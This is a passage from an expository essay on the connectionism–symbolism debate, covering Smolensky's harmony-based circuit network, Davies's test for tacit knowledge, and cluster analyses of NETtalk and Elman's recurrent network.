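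Chater and Oaksford also think that the way a network works can produce some inferences without explicit rules. Someone who sees Fred walk past the window at nine may infer that he is going to buy his newspaper. The inference fails if it is Christmas Day, if someone is mugging Fred, or if he is already reading the paper. A classical theory has to list such exceptions or find a finite way to classify them, and they doubt that anyone can do either. In a network, similar things have similar patterns of activity. If it learns that chimpanzees like onions, the changed weights also make it more likely to answer that gorillas do, unless it has learned otherwise, so nobody has to write a rule about apes.

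This is a good reply to the claim that the implementation doesn't matter, but it doesn't show that a trained network implements a symbolic theory, and neither do Fodor and Pylyshyn. Connectionists agree that someone can wire a network to run any program. Whether training produces such a network is a separate question that researchers have to ask about each network.

### Smolensky's circuit: hard laws from soft constraints

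In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) gives the symbolic theory a more modest role. He distinguishes a conceptual level, where one symbol stands for one concept, from a subconceptual level, where many units together represent each concept. A single step at the conceptual level, such as retrieving a memory, may consist of many small numerical steps at the subconceptual level. The rules of a symbolic theory are hard constraints, which allow no exceptions, whereas the weights of a network act as soft constraints, which a state of the network can violate with a penalty.

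His main example is a network that answers questions about an electrical circuit with a battery and two resistors in series. One such question is what happens to the total resistance, the current, and the voltage across each resistor if the second resistance increases while the first resistance and the battery's voltage stay the same.

A physics student would use five equations. The two resistances add up to the total, the two voltages add up to the battery's voltage, and Ohm's law (voltage = current × resistance) holds for each resistor and for the whole circuit. So the total resistance goes up, and because the battery hasn't changed, the current goes down. The voltage across the first resistor goes down with it, so the voltage across the second must go up to keep the sum the same.

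Smolensky's network contains none of these equations. It has units for the changes in each quantity and 65 further units, each of which stands for one combination of changes that an equation allows. In the equation for total resistance, for example, if both resistances go up, so does the total, which is one combination. If one goes up and the other down, the total may rise, fall or stay the same, which gives three more. Each equation allows 13 combinations in all, so the five equations together give 65.

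The network looks for a state in which its units agree with one another as far as possible. Smolensky calls the measure of agreement harmony. In general form, leaving out thresholds, it is a sum over all pairs of units:

harmony = sum of (activation of *i* × weight between *i* and *j* × activation of *j*)

Two active units with a positive weight between them raise the harmony, and two with a negative weight lower it. The units turn on and off partly at random, and how often the network is in a given state depends on its harmony and on a number *T*, called the temperature:

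probability of a state is proportional to *e*^(harmony / *T*)

A simplified version shows how this can produce a hard law. Each answer gets one point of harmony for every equation it satisfies. Each of the question's four unknowns can go up, go down or stay the same, so there are 81 possible answers. Only the student's answer satisfies all five equations. Four answers satisfy four of them, 18 satisfy three, and the other 58 satisfy fewer.

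| Temperature | Chance of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 51% |
| 0.25 | 93% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% |

At a high temperature the network is usually wrong, though its answers tend to satisfy more of the equations than random guesses would. As the temperature falls, the one fully consistent answer becomes more and more likely. The network has to cool slowly, or it may get stuck in a fairly good state instead of reaching the best one. Smolensky's idealised account assumes that the question has exactly one correct answer and that the network has unlimited time to cool. Under these conditions the network always obeys Ohm's law, although no unit or weight contains it. It also tends to settle the total resistance first, then the current, then the voltages, as if it were following the student's steps.

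Outside these conditions, the laws stop describing what the network does. If it has too little time, it makes mistakes. If someone adds to the question that the current goes up, which is impossible, a reasoner with strict rules would find a contradiction and have no answer. In the simplified version, the best answers now satisfy three equations. There are six of them, and the network at a low temperature gives one. People call the account Newtonian because Newton's laws similarly describe large, slow objects extremely well, although the underlying physics is quantum mechanics and the laws fail outside their range.

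John Sutton, in *Perspectives on Cognitive Science*, edited by Slezak, Caelli and Clark (1995), asks what makes higher-level descriptions like this one legitimate. He reports Andy Clark's view that a way of grouping systems need only be interesting and useful. Sutton thinks this doesn't explain why such descriptions work, and he wants some account of how they depend on the level below. The circuit model provides one, because we can derive from the harmony function when Ohm's law will hold and roughly how the network will fail when it doesn't.

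Smolensky chose the model's 65 combinations himself, using the same laws that the network then appears to follow. So the example shows that soft constraints can produce lawful behaviour, but it doesn't show that training would find such constraints.

The past-tense networks are harder to fit into the account because nobody has stated the ideal conditions for them in advance. More time would probably not have stopped the 1986 network from producing "membled" for "mail", since the fault lay in its weights. Saying that the rule holds for ideally trained networks, and that "membled" is a departure from the ideal, would be the same excuse that makes competence theories so hard to refute, unless ideal training can be defined separately. Smolensky himself listed the difficulty of analysing networks for high-level properties among the reasons to doubt whether networks could contribute to the study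 of human competence.

### Clark's rogue account

On the implementation view, the whole system embodies the symbolic theory, while on Clark's rogue account, only one of two systems, or one aspect of a single system, embodies it.

In the two-system version, people use one system to follow rules stated in words, such as laws and instructions. Smolensky points out that this lets a beginner perform a task before having any experience of it. De Sousa (1991) explains in *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* that Smolensky assigns all animal behaviour and much human behaviour to a separate "intuitive processor" that works like a network. A cook who starts by following a recipe and later makes the dish without it may have used both systems.

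Pinker later defended a similarly structured theory of the past tense. In his view, one system adds the regular ending by rule, while an associative memory, which works much like a network, stores the irregular forms. When the memory supplies a form, it blocks the rule. Some of the evidence comes from patients with brain damage. Certain patients have more trouble with irregular verbs and others with regular or made-up ones, as one would expect if damage can affect each system separately.

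Marc Joanisse and Mark Seidenberg (1999), in *Impairments in Verb Morphology after Brain Injury*, reproduced much of this with a network that represented the sounds and meanings of verbs but contained no rule. Damage to the part for meanings mostly harmed irregular verbs, and damage to the part for sounds mostly harmed made-up ones. So even if patients show that two parts of a system can fail separately, the two-system version still needs evidence that one of those parts embodies the rule.

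A small invented network illustrates the less familiar two-aspect version. One hidden unit turns on for every verb and sends +1 to the output unit for the regular ending. Each irregular verb also turns on its own unit, which sends −2. The ending appears if the total exceeds 0.5. The total is 1 for regular verbs, which take the ending, and −1 for irregular verbs, which don't. This single network handles every verb in one pass, but the shared unit corresponds to the rule and the irregular verbs' units correspond to the list of exceptions.

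If we remove the shared unit and adjust the other weights so that each regular verb turns on the ending through its own units, the network gives the same answers as before for every verb in training. The rule still summarizes those answers correctly, but nothing in the network corresponds to it.

### Davies's test for tacit knowledge

The philosopher Martin Davies proposed a way to tell such cases apart in *Tacit Knowledge and Semantic Theory* (1987). He was refining an idea of Gareth Evans, who had imagined a language with ten names, ten predicates and 100 sentences, each combining a name with a predicate. One theory has 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another has 21 axioms, one for each word and one for combining a name with a predicate. Both theories assign the same meanings to the same sentences, so a speaker's understanding of the sentences fits both equally well.

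Evans thought the speaker could still have tacit knowledge of one theory and not the other. Suppose an injury makes her forget the name "John". If she had learned the sentences one by one, she might lose some of the ten sentences about John and keep others. If she has a single state for the name, she will lose all ten. Learning gives similar evidence, because a speaker with a state for each word can understand a new name in all ten sentences after hearing it in one or two.

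Davies turned this into a condition on causes. A rule covers a set of transitions from an input to an output, such as from "look" to "looked" and from "jump" to "jumped". A system tacitly knows the rule if all these transitions have the same causal explanation, in terms of one state inside the system.

This condition falls between two clear cases that de Sousa describes. A falling stone conforms to the laws of motion without knowing them, while a cook who consults a memorized recipe knows the recipe. A cyclist seems to be in between. She stays upright by turning the handlebars so that the curvature of her path is proportional to her lean divided by the square of her speed, but hardly any cyclist could state this rule. Davies would ask whether a single state in her is responsible for the correction at every lean and speed, or whether she has many separate habits that happen to fit the formula.

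By this test, the invented network with the shared unit tacitly knows the past-tense rule, because that unit explains the ending on every regular verb. The altered version fails the test, and so, more surprisingly, does Smolensky's circuit network. When the circuit network obeys Ohm's law, different units among the 13 for each equation are responsible in different cases, and no single state is responsible in all of them. So a network can obey a law perfectly under ideal conditions without tacitly knowing it.

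Distributed networks seem to fail the test for a similar reason. In the 1986 network, the ending on a new verb depends on the weights from the input units that the verb turns on. Suppose "walk" turns on units 1, 2 and 3, "talk" turns on 2, 3 and 4, and "jump" turns on 5, 6 and 7. Each unit sends 0.5 to the output for the ending, which needs 1.2 to turn on. All three verbs reach 1.5 and take the ending. Without unit 2, "walk" and "talk" reach only 1 and lose the ending, but "jump" keeps it. Verbs that sound alike share some causes, but no cause is common to all the verbs.

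Smolensky's coffee example gives a further reason to expect failure. Removing the features of an empty cup from those of a cup of coffee leaves, among other things, a brown liquid touching porcelain, while doing the same with a can of coffee may leave a mass of dry granules. The network then has no single pattern for coffee that appears in every context. A rule about coffee would cover transitions that start from different patterns, so those transitions might well have different causes.

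The complete set of weights is a single state that explains the network's output for every regular verb, but it also explains "went" and "membled". If having such a state were enough for tacit knowledge, every network would tacitly know every rule it happened to follow, and the test could not distinguish knowing a rule from merely conforming to it.

*Rules and Representations in the Classicism-Connectionism Debate*, a dissertation that replies to Clark as well as to Fodor and Pylyshyn, argues that networks in general cannot have tacit rules. It rejects the common view that networks differ from classical systems because they lack explicit rules.

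That conclusion seems too strong. A group of units can do a job that no single unit does, like the ten copies in the counting network. A network with a hidden layer could therefore develop a pattern for "regular verb" that is spread over all its units and has the same effect each time. The 1986 network had no hidden layer, so it had no place for such a pattern. Most later networks have hidden layers, and experiments can test whether they developed one by changing a candidate pattern and observing the output.

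The test also clarifies what the other views disagree about. If the past-tense rule is the program that a network runs, or is true of one aspect of the network, the regular verbs should have a common cause. They need not have one on the Newtonian account, because there the rule only summarizes the joint effect of many constraints. The networks' scores on unseen verbs can't show which of these views is correct.

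### Symbols at Marr's top level

The most recent position in this debate keeps the symbolic theory but drops the claim that the process is symbolic. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) start from the abilities that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought required symbols, such as combining familiar parts in new ways and producing sentences that nobody has produced before. They cite an analysis of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, in which about 67% of the generated sentences had a grammatical structure that no training sentence shared. Most of these were still grammatical.

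If networks have these abilities, then the same abilities in people are no longer good evidence that people think in symbols. Griffiths and colleagues make this argument about Marr's middle level, which concerns representations and algorithms. They think symbolic theories are still useful at his top level, which concerns the problem a system solves. The networks learned from natural language, computer code, mathematics and artificial formal languages. If a network behaves as it does because it has learned to approximate one of these systems, a description of that system helps explain the network's behaviour.

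They also warn that the same formula can belong to either level. A theorist may use logic to define which conclusions are correct, or to describe the steps by which people reach them. Answers that agree with logic therefore don't show that people apply its rules.

This resembles Smolensky's Newtonian account, in which a symbolic theory can be nearly true of a network. Griffiths and colleagues add that the theory fits because the network learned from data that a symbolic system produced. For the past tense, a network would follow the "-ed" rule because English does and the network learned from English verbs. This would explain why the network follows that rule and not another, and it would do so equally well whether the network copies the verb or only approximates copying.

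The reason is stronger for some kinds of data than for others. A programming language is a symbolic system by design. Rumelhart and McClelland disagreed with Pinker and Prince about whether natural language is one, in the sense that its speakers produce it by symbolic rules. The paper counts language among the symbolic systems. Its argument holds if this means that a grammar describes the data well, but then the data could have come from speakers whose own minds only approximate the grammar.

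Griffiths and colleagues leave open whether the middle level contains symbols. They think networks could implement symbolic systems or have nothing symbolic in them, but they expect the truth to lie somewhere in between. They want researchers to look inside the networks to find out, and say philosophers still have to specify when one system counts as implementing another. They also report that misspellings or changes in capitalization can alter a language model's answers in unexpected ways, which a grammar of its training data would not predict.

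A symbolic theory at the top level is therefore weaker than a competence theory in Clark's sense, which also identifies the information a process uses. From the rule "add -ed", we can work out that the past tense of "mail" is "mailed" and see why a network trained on English would tend to produce it. To predict an error like "membled", we have to know that the network stores verbs as groups of three sounds and copies none of them.

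## What can take the place of a competence theory when the network comes first?

Rumelhart and McClelland could trace "membled" to the groups of three sounds because they had designed that code for representing verbs. When a network has a hidden layer, training produces the code, and the builders have to discover it afterwards. Andy Clark proposed that what they discover can take the place of a competence theory.

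### Clark's reversal of the order

Clark called the switch from starting with a theory to starting with training an "explanatory inversion" and "Marr-through-the-looking-glass". John Sutton, who quotes both phrases in the collection edited by Slezak and colleagues, points out that once the network works, its builders can describe it completely in numbers, by listing the weights and writing down the equations for the activations. They look for larger patterns in the hidden units only after that, for example by damaging some of the units or by cluster analysis.

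Cluster analysis groups hidden activation vectors that lie close together and shows the groups as a tree. Each vector lists the activations of the hidden units for one input. Clark wrote in 1990 that a "fully interpreted" cluster analysis is "the nearest connectionist analogue to a classical competence theory" (quoted in Thornton, 1994, *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*). The analysis needs interpreting because the tree explains nothing until somebody says what the members of each branch have in common.

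Clark had two reasons for thinking this gives real understanding. According to Sutton, he thought theorists who write the theory first tend to model unconscious processing on conscious thought, which people express in sentences. If the task organizes the network instead, the theorist doesn't have to guess the organizing principles. Clark gives his other reason in *Dealing in Futures*. He says classical researchers mostly tried to work out which representations a mature mind uses, and would have been nearly finished once they had the list. Connectionists also have to explain where the representations come from. Clark expected many of them to be "alien", matching neither everyday concepts nor the categories of earlier competence theories. An analysis made after training could find categories that a theorist working beforehand would be unlikely to think of.

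Thornton describes a larger hope for cluster analysis, which seemed to offer a first step toward a higher-level explanation. If researchers could build one such analysis on top of another, they might eventually connect weights and activations with rules and concepts.

A similar idea appears today in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to identify the features and algorithms inside trained networks. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that this research makes sense because networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand, a claim they call the Explanatory View Hypothesis.

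### How NETtalk pronounces a letter

The first well-known cluster analysis of a network was of NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg described in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987). English spelling makes pronunciation hard to learn. The letter "c" has one sound in "cat" and another in "face", so the network's input must include the surrounding letters.

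NETtalk therefore takes in seven characters at a time and pronounces the middle one. For the "c" in "the cat sat", the input is "h", "e", a space, "c", "a", "t" and another space. Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and the gaps between words. Only the unit that matches the character in that position is on. The text then moves along by one character, and the network pronounces the next one.

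The 203 input units connect to 80 hidden units, which connect to 26 output units. Most output units stand for features of speech sounds, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate, and the others mark stress and syllable boundaries. The network's answer is the speech sound, or phoneme, whose features best match the output. The network has 309 units and 18,320 connections. Adding one threshold per unit gives the 18,629 adjustable numbers that *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (Churchland and Sejnowski, 1990) reports.

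Sejnowski and Rosenberg started with random weights and trained the network by backpropagation. Early in training it produced one vowel for all vowels and one consonant for all consonants, which sounded like babbling. After 50 passes through a transcript of 1,024 words spoken by a young child, it got 95% of the phonemes right. On another 439 words from the same child that it had not been trained on, it got 78% right.

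Another experiment used 1,000 common words from a dictionary. A network without hidden units levelled off at about 82% correct, and one with 120 hidden units reached 98%. So the hidden layer had learned something useful about English pronunciation, and what it learned carried over in part to new text. But nobody had written pronunciation rules into the network, and its builders did not know how the hidden units produced the improvement.

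### From activations to a tree

Churchland and Sejnowski point out that NETtalk was small enough for its builders to measure every hidden unit's response to every input. This gave them far too many numbers to interpret by looking, so they reduced the data in two steps.

The researchers began by calculating the average activation of each of the network's 80 hidden units for 79 letter-to-sound pairings. A pairing is a letter together with one of its pronunciations, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat". For each pairing, they gave the network all the words with that pairing in the middle position and averaged the activations. This gave them 79 lists of 80 numbers. Typically about 15 hidden units were very active for a pairing, and the others were nearly inactive.

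The second step was to group the 79 averages. A small invented example with three hidden units shows how this works. Suppose the activations for the "a" in "cat" are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and those for the "a" in "bad" are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.1. The average vector for this pairing is then (0.8, 0.7, 0.1). Suppose we have four such averages:

| Pairing | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" as in "cat" | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
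| "e" as in "bed" | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "b" as in "bat" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| "p" as in "pat" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The distance between two vectors is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For "b" and "p", the differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, so the distance is the square root of 0.02, or 0.14. This is the smallest of the six distances, so the procedure merges "b" and "p" first. It then merges "a" and "e", which are 0.22 apart. The other four distances lie between 1.05 and 1.22. The finished tree has two main branches, one for the vowels and one for the consonants, which join at a height of 1.14, the average of the four distances between the two groups.

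Franklin (1996), in *How a neural net grows symbols*, explains that the procedure produces a tree rather than just a list of groups because clusters can themselves form clusters. A cluster of cats, for example, may lie inside a cluster of animals. The procedure thus extracts discrete categories, and relations such as "a cat is a kind of animal", from continuous data.

The tree depends partly on the procedure, because Franklin's definition of clustering covers many algorithms. Suppose four pairings have average activations of 0, 0.20, 0.42 and 0.66 on a single hidden unit. The procedure merges the first two, then compares the distances from that group to the remaining pairings. If it measures from the group's nearest member, the third pairing joins the group next and the fourth joins last. If it measures from the farthest member, the third and fourth pairings merge with each other, and the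 tree has two pairs. Both trees correctly describe the same four numbers. Clustering also produces a tree from random numbers, so a tree alone doesn't show that a network is organized.

Averaging can also mislead. If a pairing gives the activations (1, 0) in half its words and (0, 1) in the other half, the average is (0.5, 0.5), a state the network is never in. Churchland and Sejnowski mention that Rosenberg was also studying the vectors for individual inputs.

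### What the tree of NETtalk contained

The main division in NETtalk's tree was between vowels and consonants. The vowel pairings were grouped by letter, including "y" where it acts as a vowel. The consonant pairings were mostly grouped by sound. For example, the sounds of "p" and "b" were close together, and so were all the pairings that produce the hard "c" of "cat", whatever the letter.

No one could have learned all this from the scores. NETtalk's hidden layer organized letters by a mix of spelling and sound, whereas a theorist who wrote the rules of pronunciation first might well have organized them all by spelling alone or by sound alone.

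Churchland and Sejnowski emphasize that nobody programmed this organization into the network. That is true of the hidden layer, but the builders chose the output code, which describes vowels mostly by the position of the tongue and consonants by where and how the mouth blocks the air. Vowels therefore had target outputs that were similar to each other and different from those of consonants. Backpropagation adjusts the hidden units to help produce these targets, so the output code may account for much of the main division between vowels and consonants. Retraining the network with a separate output unit for each phoneme could test this, because no two phonemes would then share any output features.

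### Why agreement between networks matters

Each time Sejnowski and Rosenberg started from new random weights, they got a different network. Churchland and Sejnowski report how the networks compared:

| What they compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | About the same |
| Responses of individual hidden units | Very different |
| Division between vowels and consonants | The same in every network they analysed |
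| Grouping of vowels by letter | The same in every network they analysed |
| Grouping of consonants | Varied, though mostly by sound |

They therefore ask how the "equivalence class of networks" organized its knowledge, not how one network did. This class resembles the class of algorithms that, according to Clark, a competence theory picks out. The description of NETtalk's clusters covers many sets of weights, just as the place-value theory covers more than one method of addition.

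It also helps with Green's complaint that nobody can say why a network contains unit 123. In a second NETtalk, unit 123 may respond to quite different letters, so an account of what it does in the first would not apply to the second, but the division between vowels and consonants would apply to both.

The place-value theory predicts errors shared by the methods it covers. The description of NETtalk's clusters would need to predict errors shared by the networks it covers before it could count as a competence theory in the same sense. One natural prediction is that a slightly damaged NETtalk will confuse sounds within a cluster more often than sounds from different clusters. The babbling in early training fits this prediction, since the network then distinguished vowels from consonants but not one vowel from another. But similar sounds also share output features, which would make them easy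 to confuse, so a fair test has to separate the two effects.

### Elman's network and the order of words

Jeffrey Elman's network avoided the problem with the output code. In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Elman trained it to predict the next word in a sequence, giving it one word at a time. After each word, the network copied the activations of its hidden units to a set of "context units", which served as extra input along with the next word. The network therefore had some record of earlier words. Connectionists call a network with such loops recurrent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts it with a feed-forward network, in which activation flows only from input to output.

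Elman generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a small invented grammar with 29 words. Every word had its own input unit and its own output unit. In this code "woman" is as different from "man" as it is from "smash", so neither the inputs nor the targets indicated which words were nouns.

Many verbs can follow "woman", so no network could predict the next word with certainty. The best a network could do was give each word an output that matched its probability of coming next, and Elman's network came close after six passes through the sequence.

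Elman recorded the hidden vector for each occurrence of every word, averaged the vectors for each word, and clustered the 29 averages. The main division was between nouns and verbs. The verbs divided according to whether they took an object. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, with people separate from animals and breakable things separate from food.

He then replaced "man" everywhere with a new word, "zog", which had a new input unit, and ran the sequence through the network without further training. The vector for "zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. The new unit's weights could not explain this because they were untrained, so the hidden units must have been responding to the words that came before.

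The averages leave out the differences between occurrences of the same word, which Clark considered important. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, reports Clark's point that the context forms part of the network's internal representation of a word, so each occurrence gets its own representation. In Elman's network, "woman" is a region that contains many slightly different vectors, whereas a classical program uses the same symbol wherever the word appears.

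Chalmers, in *Deep Systematicity and Connectionist Representation*, uses such regions to explain the kind of generalization that Chater and Oaksford illustrated with apes and onions. If a network that classifies animals is given a hamster for the first time, the hamster's vector will probably be close to the one for a mouse, so the network will treat the hamster much as it treats mice.

### Comparing networks of different sizes

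Comparing two NETtalks by their trees is a rough method, and it doesn't measure how similar the networks are. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a related problem for Paul Churchland, who held that a vector's position among the others determines what it represents. If one network has 80 hidden units and another has 40, their vectors belong to spaces with different numbers of dimensions, so it is unclear what it would mean for a vector in each to have the same position.

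Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell proposed in *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000) that researchers compare distances instead of positions. The researcher gives both networks the same inputs and, within each network, calculates the distance between the hidden vectors for every pair of inputs. The number of distances depends only on the number of inputs, so the two lists of distances have the same length even if the networks differ in size. The researcher then calculates the correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if the distances rise and fall together perfectly.

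Suppose a second network handles the four pairings from the earlier example with only two hidden units. Its vectors are (0.1, 0.9) for "a", (0.2, 0.9) for "e", (0.9, 0.2) for "b" and (0.8, 0.1) for "p".

| Pair | Distance in the first network | Distance in the second network |
|---|---|---|
| "b" and "p" | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| "a" and "e" | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| "a" and "p" | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| "e" and "p" | 1.11 | 1.00 |
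| "a" and "b" | 1.17 | 1.06 |
| "e" and "b" | 1.22 | 0.99 |

The correlation is 0.98, although the networks differ in size and no unit in one corresponds to any unit in the other.

Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to name colours from measurements of reflected light. They varied how the input units encoded the measurements and, in other experiments, the number of hidden units. Despite these differences, networks that learned the task had similar distances between their hidden vectors. This extends the result from NETtalk, where only the starting weights differed.

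Such agreement is not inevitable. The counting and comparing networks from the first section both compute exclusive or perfectly. In the counting network, the hidden vectors are (0, 0) for 0 + 0, (1, 0) for both 0 + 1 and 1 + 0, and (1, 1) for 1 + 1. In the comparing network, they are (0, 0) for both 0 + 0 and 1 + 1, (1, 0) for 1 + 0, and (0, 1) for 0 + 1. The counting network's tree therefore starts by merging 0 + 1 with 1 + 0, while the comparing network's tree starts by merging 0 + 0 with 1 + 1. The correlation between the two networks' lists of distances is −0.79. So Laakso and Cottrell could not have inferred the agreement they found just from the fact that all their networks named the colours correctly.

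### Do the clusters belong to the network or to the data?

Steven Finch and Nick Chater obtained clusters much like Elman's without using a network. According to Thornton, they took a large collection of messages from electronic discussion groups and counted how often each common word appeared near other common words in five-word sequences. They then clustered the words by these counts.

Suppose, for example, that in some text "boy" comes before "sees" six times, before "eats" four times and never before "the". For "girl" the counts are five, five and zero, and for "sees" they are zero, zero and ten. The distance between "boy" and "girl" is 1.4, while "sees" is more than 12 from either. The two nouns are close together because similar words follow them.

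The groups Finch and Chater found corresponded closely to known categories of grammar and meaning, and were sometimes better than Elman's. Finch and Chater concluded that the hidden patterns of networks like Elman's reflect the statistics of the training sequences quite directly. Thornton goes further and says that we learn mainly about the training environment from the cluster analyses, rather than about the networks.

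If Thornton is right, Clark's substitute for a competence theory is in doubt, because a researcher could produce the same tree from the data without training a network. Thornton calls the result worrying for anyone who thinks the architecture of a mind matters. But he notes that it concerns only one domain, natural language, and bears directly on only one type of network. He ends more positively, suggesting that many natural categories may be based on statistical regularities of this kind.

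Thornton is right that Elman's clusters came from the data. The codes for the words contained no categories, so the order of the words was the only possible source. But the clusters can still be a fact about the network. The statistics of English were available to the networks, but whether a particular network learned them depends on its size, connections and training.

The NETtalk networks all learned from the same sample of words, yet their trees group the consonants differently. The words can't explain these differences, so at least that part of each tree is a fact about the network. The exclusive-or networks are a clearer case, since they give the same answers to the same four inputs but have different trees.

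But this reply creates a problem for Clark, because the parallel with a competence theory rested on what the networks have in common, which is what Thornton can most easily attribute to the data. Chalmers gives a reason to expect this when he agrees with Clark that backpropagation depends heavily on simple properties of the inputs and outputs, and describes the hidden representation as little more than a way station between them. Networks trained this way on the same examples could have similar clusters simply because the examples have them.

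A researcher can partly separate the two sources by clustering the inputs and target outputs as well as the hidden vectors, and by repeating the analysis on an untrained network with random weights. A grouping that appears only in the trained hidden layer was learned. If it also appears in the relevant statistics of the data, that helps explain why the network learned it.

### A grouping need not be used

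Even if a trained network has a cluster, the tree doesn't show what the later layers do with it. In the comparing network, the hidden vectors for 1 + 0 and 0 + 1 are as far apart as any two in that network, yet the output unit treats them exactly alike. The same is true of 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 in the counting network. Someone who had only the trees might wrongly guess that each network gives different answers to the inputs it separates most.

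Churchland and Sejnowski give a more realistic example. Sidney Lehky and Sejnowski trained a network to work out from shaded images of simple curved surfaces how sharply the surfaces curved and in which direction. After training, the hidden units responded best to bars and edges at particular angles, as many cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys do. These units helped the network measure curvature, although neuroscientists had widely assumed that cells with such responses detect the boundaries of objects.

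Churchland and Sejnowski conclude that one can't tell what a unit does only from the inputs that activate it. One also has to look at what they call its projective field, which is where its output goes and what effect it has there. A cluster analysis covers a whole layer instead of one unit, but it still only records which inputs produce which activity. Chalmers similarly says that a well-organized space of representations isn't enough, because the system also needs processes that operate on it.

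This matters for Clark's comparison because a competence theory at Peacocke's level 1.5 identifies the information a process draws on. A tree identifies distinctions available in a layer, but the process may not draw on all of them. To find out which ones it draws on, researchers have to change the hidden activity and see what happens to the output.

A tree also leaves out the rules. "C" usually has its soft sound before "e", "i" and "y" and its hard sound elsewhere. NETtalk's tree includes both pairings of "c" with a sound, but it doesn't show that the choice between them depends on the next letter. Thornton says that cluster analysis made it possible to specify more precisely what the terms of a network's tacit rules might be. But a grammar needs rules for combining nouns and verbs as well as the terms "noun" and "verb", and cluster analysis has no counterpart to that part of a competence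 theory.

### Do clusters represent anything?

Connectionists usually say that a network's hidden vectors represent vowels, nouns or colours. Stich complains that Clark makes such claims in almost every chapter of his 1993 book *Associative Engines* without saying what he means by "representation". Stich asks when in training the hidden vectors would start to represent a pattern, and whether the network would represent it better as its accuracy improved. He also asks when a network misrepresents something, since any theory of representation should allow for error.

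William Ramsey suspected that connectionists neglect such questions because nothing depends on the answers. According to Stich, Ramsey thought the notion of representation was "explanatorily idle" in connectionist theories. Applied to NETtalk, the argument would be that the weights and the input already determine every activation, and the activations determine every sound, so saying that some activations represent vowels would add nothing to the causal explanation.

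Comparing networks answers part of this charge. The numbers for one NETtalk explain only what that network does, and a second network has different numbers. Describing what the two have in common requires a higher-level description, and the clusters provide one. But "these vectors lie close together in both networks" is also a higher-level description, and it doesn't mention representation. So the comparison defends the clusters without showing that they represent anything.

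Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, proposes that the clusters are the items in a network that carry content, meaning what the network's states are about. Shea thinks earlier attempts to explain networks in terms of content failed because they were wrong about which internal items carry it. The symbols in a classical computer are easy to identify, so a theorist only has to say what they mean, but it is unclear what should count as a symbol in a network.

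On this theory, the network's inputs, its outputs and the circumstances in which a cluster developed all help determine what the cluster represents. NETtalk's vowel cluster would represent vowels because, during training, vowel letters came to produce vectors in that region and the network learned to give those letters vowel sounds.

The theory suggests answers to Stich's questions. A network acquires a new representation when a new cluster forms, so no representation has to be there from the start. A network can also misrepresent. Suppose the letter "y" is a vowel in an unfamiliar word, as it is in "gym", but its vector lands among the consonants and the network pronounces it like the "y" in "yes". We can explain the mistake by saying that the network represented a vowel as a consonant, and the same explanation would apply to another NETtalk with different weights. If this is a good explanation,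 representations help explain what the network does.

The theory's appeal to history has an odd consequence. Suppose somebody set all 18,629 numbers at random and by luck produced an exact copy of a trained NETtalk. The copy would have the same clusters and pronounce every word the same way, but because it was never trained, its clusters would lack at least part of what gives the original's clusters their content. Shea replies that we should ask why anyone ascribes content to a system at all. He considers three possible reasons, of which two support a role for history and the third is compatible with it.

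Shea also requires that whatever carries content correspond to causal processes in the system. A cluster that has no effect on the later layers would therefore not qualify, however clearly it stood out in the tree.

The theory covers fairly simple systems, and Shea says it can't account for concepts or the thoughts people build by combining them. NETtalk's vowel cluster may represent the middle letter of a word correctly or incorrectly, but the network can't combine that representation with others to represent that every English word contains a vowel.

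## Can an algorithm be read out of a trained network?

Cluster analysis does not identify the steps between a network's input and its answer, but an analysis meant to replace a competence theory sometimes should. Researchers have looked for such steps in networks trained on logic, balance-scale problems and arithmetic.

### Rules in a logic network

István Berkeley, Michael Dawson and colleagues published an early attempt in 1995. Their network had learned, among other things, to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. They made a separate plot for each hidden unit, showing its activation for every argument. The points formed separate bands, and the arguments in each band shared features.

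In *Connectionism Reconsidered*, Berkeley points out that one of these features, sensitivity to the main connective, was predictable. The argument "*p* or *q*; not *p*; so *q*" is valid, but changing only the connective, to give "if *p* then *q*; not *p*; so *q*", makes it invalid. Any network that classifies both arguments correctly must respond to the main connective, and the analysis confirmed that this one did. The analysis also found what Berkeley calls "rules", many of them close to the textbook rules of natural deduction.

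Green had found nothing similar in LOGINET2, so reading an algorithm out of one network does not guarantee that it can be done with another. The resemblance to natural deduction is more informative than Berkeley allows. He suggests that the traditional rules may be the only way to determine validity, but one can also check every combination of true and false for *p* and *q*, so the network could have used a different method.

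### A rule for the balance scale

Psychologists use the balance scale to study how children reason. The child sees weights on each side of a scale and predicts which side will go down. The correct method is to multiply the weight on each side by its distance from the pivot and compare the products, called torques.

Dawson and Zimmerman (2003), in *Interpreting the Internal Structure of a Connectionist Model*, trained a network with four hidden units on all 625 balance-scale problems in which each side has one to five weights on one of five pegs. The network learned to solve every problem. Dawson and Zimmerman hoped its method would suggest how people solve the task.

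The hidden units in Dawson and Zimmerman's network add up weighted inputs, so no unit could multiply weight by distance directly. They therefore tried a simpler rule, which Wilkening and Anderson had suggested in 1982. The rule adds weight and distance on each side and compares the sums. The total input to each hidden unit correlated more closely with this additive rule than with the difference in torque. Each of the four hidden units responded most strongly to a particular range of totals, and the output units combined their responses.

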